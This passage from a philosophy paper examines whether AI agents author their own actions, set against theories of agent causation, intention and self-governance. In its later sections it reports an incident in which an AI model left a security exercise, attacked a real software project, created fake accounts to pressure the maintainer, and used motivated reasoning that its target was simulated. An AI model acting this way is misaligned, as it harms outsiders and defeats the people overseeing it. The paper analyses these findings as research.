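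Himmelreich suggests we could reject this premise. When you pick up a cup, we can say that the cause was you, your desire for the cup, or activity in your motor cortex. These claims seem to describe one event at three levels, much as a driver's impatience and his car's momentum can both explain a crash.

Clarke draws a distinction that makes this easier to accept. When water dissolves sugar, the water causes something, but its doing so may consist entirely in events and states of the water causing changes in the sugar. Likewise, believers in the standard story can say that a woman caused her arm to rise and that this consisted in her intention causing it to rise. They can say so even if nobody can define which causal chains are deviant, because a thing can consist in events of some kind without our being able to define that kind. They have to reject fundamental agent causation, in which a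 person's causing something doesn't consist in anything of this sort.

Derk Pereboom argues that free will, at least, would need the fundamental kind. Suppose a woman finds a wallet. Her moral reasons to return it and her selfish reasons to keep it are equally strong, and given her motives, each decision has a 50% chance. Nothing that happened beforehand settles what she will decide. Pereboom concludes that if only earlier events are causes, she doesn't settle it either.

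Clarke replies that the agent settles whether she returns the wallet by deciding. Nothing had settled the matter before then, and once she decides, she has nothing more to do to settle it. Pereboom could insist that settling a matter requires fundamental agent causation, but his opponents would have no reason to accept that. Fundamental agent causation also would not obviously give her more control. If she returns the wallet, she could have kept it given exactly the same past, and the difference looks like luck whether her motives or she herself caused the decision. Clarke allows that this problem may have a solution, but it would need a further argument.

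He then considers whether all action might require fundamental agent causation. Some philosophers hold that things, rather than events, are fundamental causes everywhere. On that view the woman and the water are both fundamental causes, and a "disappearing solvent" argument should work as well as a disappearing agent argument. If things aren't fundamental causes elsewhere, we would need a very good argument to show that human action is the exception.

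Neither alternative helps to distinguish systems that author their actions from those that don't. If things are fundamental causes in every case of causation, the thermostat is one when it turns on the heater. If only agents are fundamental causes, we need to know which systems are agents before we can say which have this power.

### What the missing state would do in a machine

On the standard theory, a being can act intentionally if its inner states are organised to cause the right movements in the right way. If Mele is right that an agent needs nothing more to take part in its actions, a machine with this organisation is, in the weak sense, the author of what it does. Mele was writing about humans, but his reply doesn't seem to depend on what an agent is made of.

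This doesn't settle the thermostat's case, because we would still have to decide whether its reading is a belief and its setting a desire. It doesn't exclude the bacterium either, because a defender of the standard theory can treat the theory as an account of intentional agency and allow simpler kinds.

The central controller described earlier balances the comfort of the people in a building against the cost of fuel. If it has real beliefs and goals by Bennett's standard and always carries out the plan with the higher score, then on Mele's view the controller itself starts the boiler, but Velleman would say that something is missing. An engineer might try to supply what is missing by adding a part that can raise the score of the weaker plan, as the woman's desire to act on reasons strengthened her wish to stay calm.

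A part that always added 2 points for comfort would only be a stronger preference for comfort. The part would have to respond to how well the available considerations supported each plan, whatever those considerations were. It would also have to affect the result. If it only recorded its verdict in a log, it would have no more influence than the passenger who is delighted that her train is going to Edinburgh. The controller would also need to be able to question its other goals and set them aside. A thermostat can't disown its set point, but only because it can't disown anything. If the engineer removed the part, the controller wouldn't have disowned it, just as a person wouldn't have disowned her capacity to reason if a surgeon destroyed it.

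Bratman's theory would instead require a policy that connects the controller's decisions over time. Suppose the controller finds, over several winters, that people who have just come in from the cold complain about the temperature even when the building is warm. It adopts a policy of giving no weight to complaints from anyone who arrived in the last ten minutes. One January morning forty people arrive and complain at once, and the score for more heating rises sharply, but the controller leaves the boiler alone. The policy connects this decision with what happened in earlier winters, and the controller orders fuel for February on the assumption that it will still have the policy then.

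An engineer could have typed in the same rule, and its origin may not matter. But the controller would have to be able to reconsider the rule, for example if the complaints began to predict burst pipes. Otherwise the rule would determine what the controller does the way a dial sets a thermostat, and the controller would not have taken a stand on anything. If it can reconsider the rule and usually keeps it, the rule does for the controller what Bratman thinks Nora's policy does for her. Anyone who still denies that the controller governs itself would have to point to another difference, such as that it loses nothing if the building freezes.

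## The conditions applied to AI agents

A present-day AI agent has a language model at its core. The model takes in text and produces more text based on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The software around it supplies written instructions, tools such as a web browser, and a memory of notes and earlier messages. In a loop, this software gives the model the text so far, carries out the next step the model writes, and adds the result to the text. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that such systems can now revise their plans, check their progress and continue until they consider the task complete.

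Suppose a travel office asks an AI agent to book a hotel room. The first hotel is full, so the agent finds another, pays and emails the traveller. Before asking whether booking the room was the agent's own action, we have to decide what "the agent" refers to. It could be the model's weights, one running instance of the model, or the whole system, including its instructions, memory and tools.

### Which unit acts

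A model's weights are a poor candidate for the agent that acts. They do nothing while stored on a disk, and thousands of copies may be running at once. While one copy books the room in Lyon, another may be cancelling a room for a different office. The two copies have different information and different tasks, and neither can correct the other's mistakes. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, doubts that there are definite answers to whether all copies of a model's weights would be the same person, or whether a little further training would make one copy a different person. It is easier to tell whose action is whose, because shared weights are more like a shared upbringing, and two people with the same upbringing don't perform each other's actions.

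A running instance is one continuous use of the model on a task. It has the right information, but it is hard to separate from the software around it. The model needs that software to open a web page. When the text of a long task becomes more than the model can take in at once, the software replaces it with a summary and continues from there. The office could even switch to another company's model halfway through, keep the notes and finish the booking.

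This favours the whole running assembly. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly holds that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer, just as a person has free will and her brain does not. However, he mainly contrasts the system with the hardware, which leaves open whether the notes and instructions are part of the system.

A fault shows why the whole assembly is the right system to treat as the agent. Suppose a bug makes the payment tool pay the hotel twice. The second payment happened inside the assembly, but the steps the model wrote didn't call for it, so it was something a part did, like the vacuum cleaner's wheel turning after the processor has signalled it to stop. If the agent then notices the double charge and asks for a refund, that request is its own. Present-day agents therefore meet the condition of attribution, since we can distinguish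 what the whole system does from what a part of it does.

The written instructions are part of the assembly, as a charter is part of a committee, but the manager who wrote them is not, as long as she leaves the agent to work out the steps. If she approves or changes every step as it comes, her control begins to resemble that of the manipulators who produce a woman's decisions from moment to moment, and the booking is largely the manager's action.

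### Feedback and rules that change

AI agents clearly meet the condition of feedback control. The agent compared what it had with what the office wanted, and the difference led it to try a second hotel. But a thermostat also meets the condition, and two recent proposals add requirements meant to exclude thermostats.

Ferreira holds that an agent needs at least five things: standing intentions, perception of its situation, an appraisal of how much things matter, a choice among available actions that respects its constraints, and feedback that lets it revise the other four. A thermostat lacks appraisal. Ferreira illustrates appraisal with a personal assistant that receives three signals at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first. But if the messages were about a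 child on the way to hospital, they should come first, and the warning could wait or go to a colleague.

An appraisal of this kind has to draw on something the system keeps beyond the present input, such as a memory or a model of the task. It also has to weigh how much the situation matters, not just test a fixed rule. The thermostat fails the second requirement because it only compares the temperature with a set point. A chatbot without a lasting memory fails the first because it judges each input in isolation. A coding agent that uses tools meets both requirements.

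Ferreira reports no experiments, and testing whether a system weighs things would be difficult because a program with enough fixed rules could put the hospital before the warning, and the warning before the school event, without weighing anything. The verdict is close by Ferreira's own scores. The coding agent passes with some elements only partly present, while the general software frameworks for building such agents fail because they include no appraisal.

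Kagan and colleagues require that a system's own activity change the rule by which it responds. They express this in two equations:

- R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + noise
- T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t))

I is the input, R is the output, and T is the rule that turns I into R. G is a second rule, which updates T based on the last output. In the class below, T never changes.

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout the booking, but its notes can change. If it writes down that a website shows outdated prices, it will treat that website differently afterwards. We could call this a new rule, or the old rule with something new in memory. Kagan and colleagues' classification of the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it received earlier, supports the second description. They place the memristor in the middle class because the form of its rule is fixed. But they place recurrent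 neural networks in the highest class, even though these usually have fixed weights too after training.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. If we count T as one of the system's internal states, then G is a fixed rule for updating that state, and every system in the highest class also fits the middle one. We can't judge whether AI agents meet this condition until there is a principled way to separate a system's rule from its memory. Even meeting it wouldn't establish much, because Kagan and colleagues offer it only as a necessary condition, and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity satisfies it.

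### Goals, alternatives and observers

Ward's first condition for personhood is agency, followed by an understanding of other minds and self-awareness. He says a system has agency to the extent that talk of its beliefs and goals helps us describe it. He regards this as essentially equivalent to a second definition, that a system has agency to the extent that it pursues coherent goals and reliably adjusts what it does when its surroundings change. In 2025 he found the evidence about language models inconclusive, partly because irrelevant features of a prompt could change what they did.

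The evidence for robust adaptation is now stronger, though some of it comes from an alarming incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model on a cybersecurity exercise. The model went outside the exercise and attacked a real software project. It submitted a malicious change to the code and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

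In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a target that the model was allowed to attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle. In one run, its attempt by email had failed and a test for human users had blocked it from opening an account, so it considered waiting for a new software release.

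These steps have little in common except that each might have helped solve the exercise. No simple mechanism links a blocked email route to the idea of waiting for a release, so the behaviour appears to satisfy Bennett's unity condition. Someone who knew the goal could also have predicted that the model would look for another route. Current agents therefore meet the condition that explaining their behaviour by goals is justified.

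On a contrary view, this only shows which description observers find convenient. *Agents and Devices* (2018) proposes a relative definition of agency, which compares how simply we can describe a system in terms of its goals and in terms of its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the command". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is much easier to describe in terms of goals. Although it only reacts to the position on the board, a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while it is very easy to say that the network wants to win.

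The example is a problem for Ward's equivalence, because it is useful to describe the network as having a goal even though the network can only play go. The example is weaker evidence that agency depends on the observer. Two people who agree on how to measure simplicity should agree about the stone and the network, whatever they find convenient. They might still disagree about the measure, but that would be a dispute over theory, like the one that remained with Abel and colleagues' reference frames.

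List takes a more realist position, on which the success of a goal-based explanation is evidence that a system really is an agent. He gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentional states, such as its beliefs and goals, must make the difference to what it does. He concludes that some AI systems may have free will, to the extent that we can best explain their behavior by treating them as meeting these conditions.

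The second condition looks hard for a computer to meet, since the exact state of its circuits may fix what it does next. List answers that a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, so more than one next step may be possible at that level. But leaving out detail also gives a thermostat more than one possible next step. If we know only that a room is at 68 degrees, the heater may be on or off, because we have left out which threshold the room reached last. List can reply that possibilities count only if the best explanation treats the system as choosing between them. The second condition then adds little to the first, because he also argues that any explanation in terms of goals presupposes alternatives. Frankfurt's example of Jones suggests that an action can be someone's own even if they had no alternative.

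The third condition is more useful here because we can test it. A state makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still act that way in similar circumstances where the state is present. If the travel office had set no price limit, the agent might have booked a more expensive hotel near the station, and it would also look for a cheap room in Lille if it had the same limit there. The goal of spending less than 120 euros therefore seems to control the booking.

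### Needs and ultimate goals

AI agents do worst on the conditions for minimal agency. The assembly in the travel office has no norm of its own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, because its activity doesn't produce or repair its parts. If the office stops it mid-booking and restarts it from its notes a month later, the room may no longer be available, but the agent has lost nothing. Present-day agents fail this condition, though the theory allows that some future artefact might meet it.

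It is harder to say whether AI agents have goals of their own. The goal of booking a room came from the office. Ferreira calls this arrangement delegated agency, in which someone has authorised an agent to act on her behalf and can revoke the authorisation. An agent is autonomous in his sense only if nobody has that power over it, wherever its goals came from. A self-driving car is therefore a delegated system if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira's distinction is a sensible way to decide who must answer for the car, but it doesn't settle who is driving. An estate agent's client can also revoke her authorisation, yet her actions are still her own.

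AI agents develop goals that nobody gave them, at least as means to other goals. When AISI asked Mythos 5 to solve an exercise, it tried to win over a stranger who maintained a software project, which nobody had asked it to do. As Butlin argues about reinforcement learning, a system can acquire such goals from the consequences of its own actions. We cannot yet judge whether it has ultimate goals of its own. Ward points out that a system may not adopt the reward it received in training as its goal, so we can't infer its ultimate goals from the design of its training.

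### When judgement and conduct come apart

In the July incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know how this description was related to the attack. They summarized the record of the run, as the software does on any long task, up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

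They used each edited summary in two separate runs. In one, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated its tools, so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

On average, about four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But the additions did not make attacks any rarer. With all 16, the model attacked in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Every model in this experiment except Opus 5.5, six of the seven, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people.

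In List's terms, the judgement that the attack was harmful didn't make the difference to whether the model attacked. But the answer and the attack came from separate runs. If the author is the running assembly, the instance that attacked may never have made the judgement, and the disagreement is between two instances, like one between two committee members. Even so, the attacking instance had the same information in its summary and didn't act on it. In between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, the instance also reasoned explicitly, without being asked, about harm to real people or systems, often claiming that the target was simulated.

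Mythos 5 was very well integrated in another respect, since the malicious code and the fake accounts in the original incident served one plan over many steps. An action needs integration only among the parts involved in it. For example, a man who eats a second slice of cake after resolving not to is still the one who eats it. The attack can therefore be the system's own in the weak sense.

The strong reading requires the system's judgement to be able to stop the action, and most of the models in the experiment failed this condition. The explicit prohibition did stop Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, which suggests that an order could change the model's behaviour when the facts justifying the order could not.

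The middle reading gives no clear answer. We took Huck's lie to express who he is, despite his conscience, because it fitted the rest of his friendship with Jim. Mythos 5's answers and its attacks are both stable patterns, and we know too little about the rest of its behaviour to say which reflects its own stance.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 held back partly because it recognised that someone might be testing its conduct. In Anthropic's own replication, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was true, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real project. The gap in Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss, because its original target was a real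 person.

### Reports about oneself

A system needs some access to its motives to endorse or reject them. Ward distinguishes four kinds of self-awareness. A system may know facts about itself, know that those facts are about itself, learn about itself by introspection (from internal information rather than its training data), or reflect on its goals and change them as a result.

There is some evidence that language models can introspect. Ward describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make high-risk decisions. The training data never explicitly mentioned this tendency, but the models could afterwards describe it. Models could also sometimes tell whether they had a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), even when the trigger was absent. Binder and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models use internal information to predict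 what they would do in imagined situations.

These reports describe tendencies, and a person can describe a tendency accurately without having any view about whether she wants it. For example, an unwilling addict and a wanton one could both say truthfully that they will take the drug tonight. The strong reading requires the fourth kind of self-awareness. In early 2025, Ward knew of no test for it and thought it unclear whether any existing system was capable of it.

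The reasons models give may also not be the ones that cause their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and counted 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

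They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though they lacked the information to confirm it. It resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which a man cited earrings as his reason for choosing a woman who wasn't wearing them. But he was explaining a choice he had already made, whereas a model's reasoning during a task comes before the action and could help produce it. If a belief that the maintainer was simulated had produced the attacks, one would expect evidence against that belief to reduce them, and it didn't. This isn't conclusive, since Mythos 5 sometimes kept stating that the maintainer was simulated after the summary had contradicted this.

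Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test that doesn't rely on what a system reports about itself. He argues that a system can be accountable if it is committed to the relevant norms. Following a norm doesn't show commitment to it, he argues, since a program may follow the rules of the road without being committed to them. Someone may also be committed to doing more about climate change and still do too little. He thinks that identifying an AI's beliefs from its internal activity will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, partly because methods that seem to detect beliefs can fail when researchers merely negate the sentences.

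His alternative is a "meta-reflective capacity", the ability to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing one's way of thinking when one's internal limits change. He holds that having this capacity towards a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to it. The limits under which a system stops performing this well indicate how strong its commitment is. For example, if an agent that checks contracts for errors suddenly has only a tenth of its usual memory, and it stops reading every clause to concentrate on those where an error would do the most damage, it shows some commitment to accuracy. A thermostat has no other strategy to switch to, and when it malfunctions the right response is to repair it rather than condemn it.

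The capacity is probably not sufficient for commitment. A vacuum cleaner might switch from cleaning every room to cleaning only the dirtiest ones as its battery wears out, always choosing the best plan for the charge it has left. It would have the capacity to some degree, but few people would say that it was committed to cleanliness. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that its commitment is very weak, but even a weak commitment seems too much to attribute to a vacuum cleaner.

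The idea suggests varying the memory and time available to a model to see when its concern for outsiders stops affecting its conduct, which would be a better experiment than asking it what it values. Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack was harmful when that was all it had to consider, but this recognition didn't affect its conduct during a long and difficult task. A difficult task isn't quite the same as an internal limit, so the existing results don't show what this experiment would find.

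We therefore cannot yet judge whether AI agents meet the condition of reflection. Ward asks whether a system could change its goals by reasoning within a single conversation, or whether it would have to keep learning. If the author of an agent's actions is the running assembly, a change to its notes might be enough. Suppose an agent notices that it has been padding its reports, writes a note against doing so and follows the note in later tasks. That would be close to what Nora does with her policy about anger, provided that the note came from the agent's own assessment and the agent still followed it when padding was the easiest way to finish the job.
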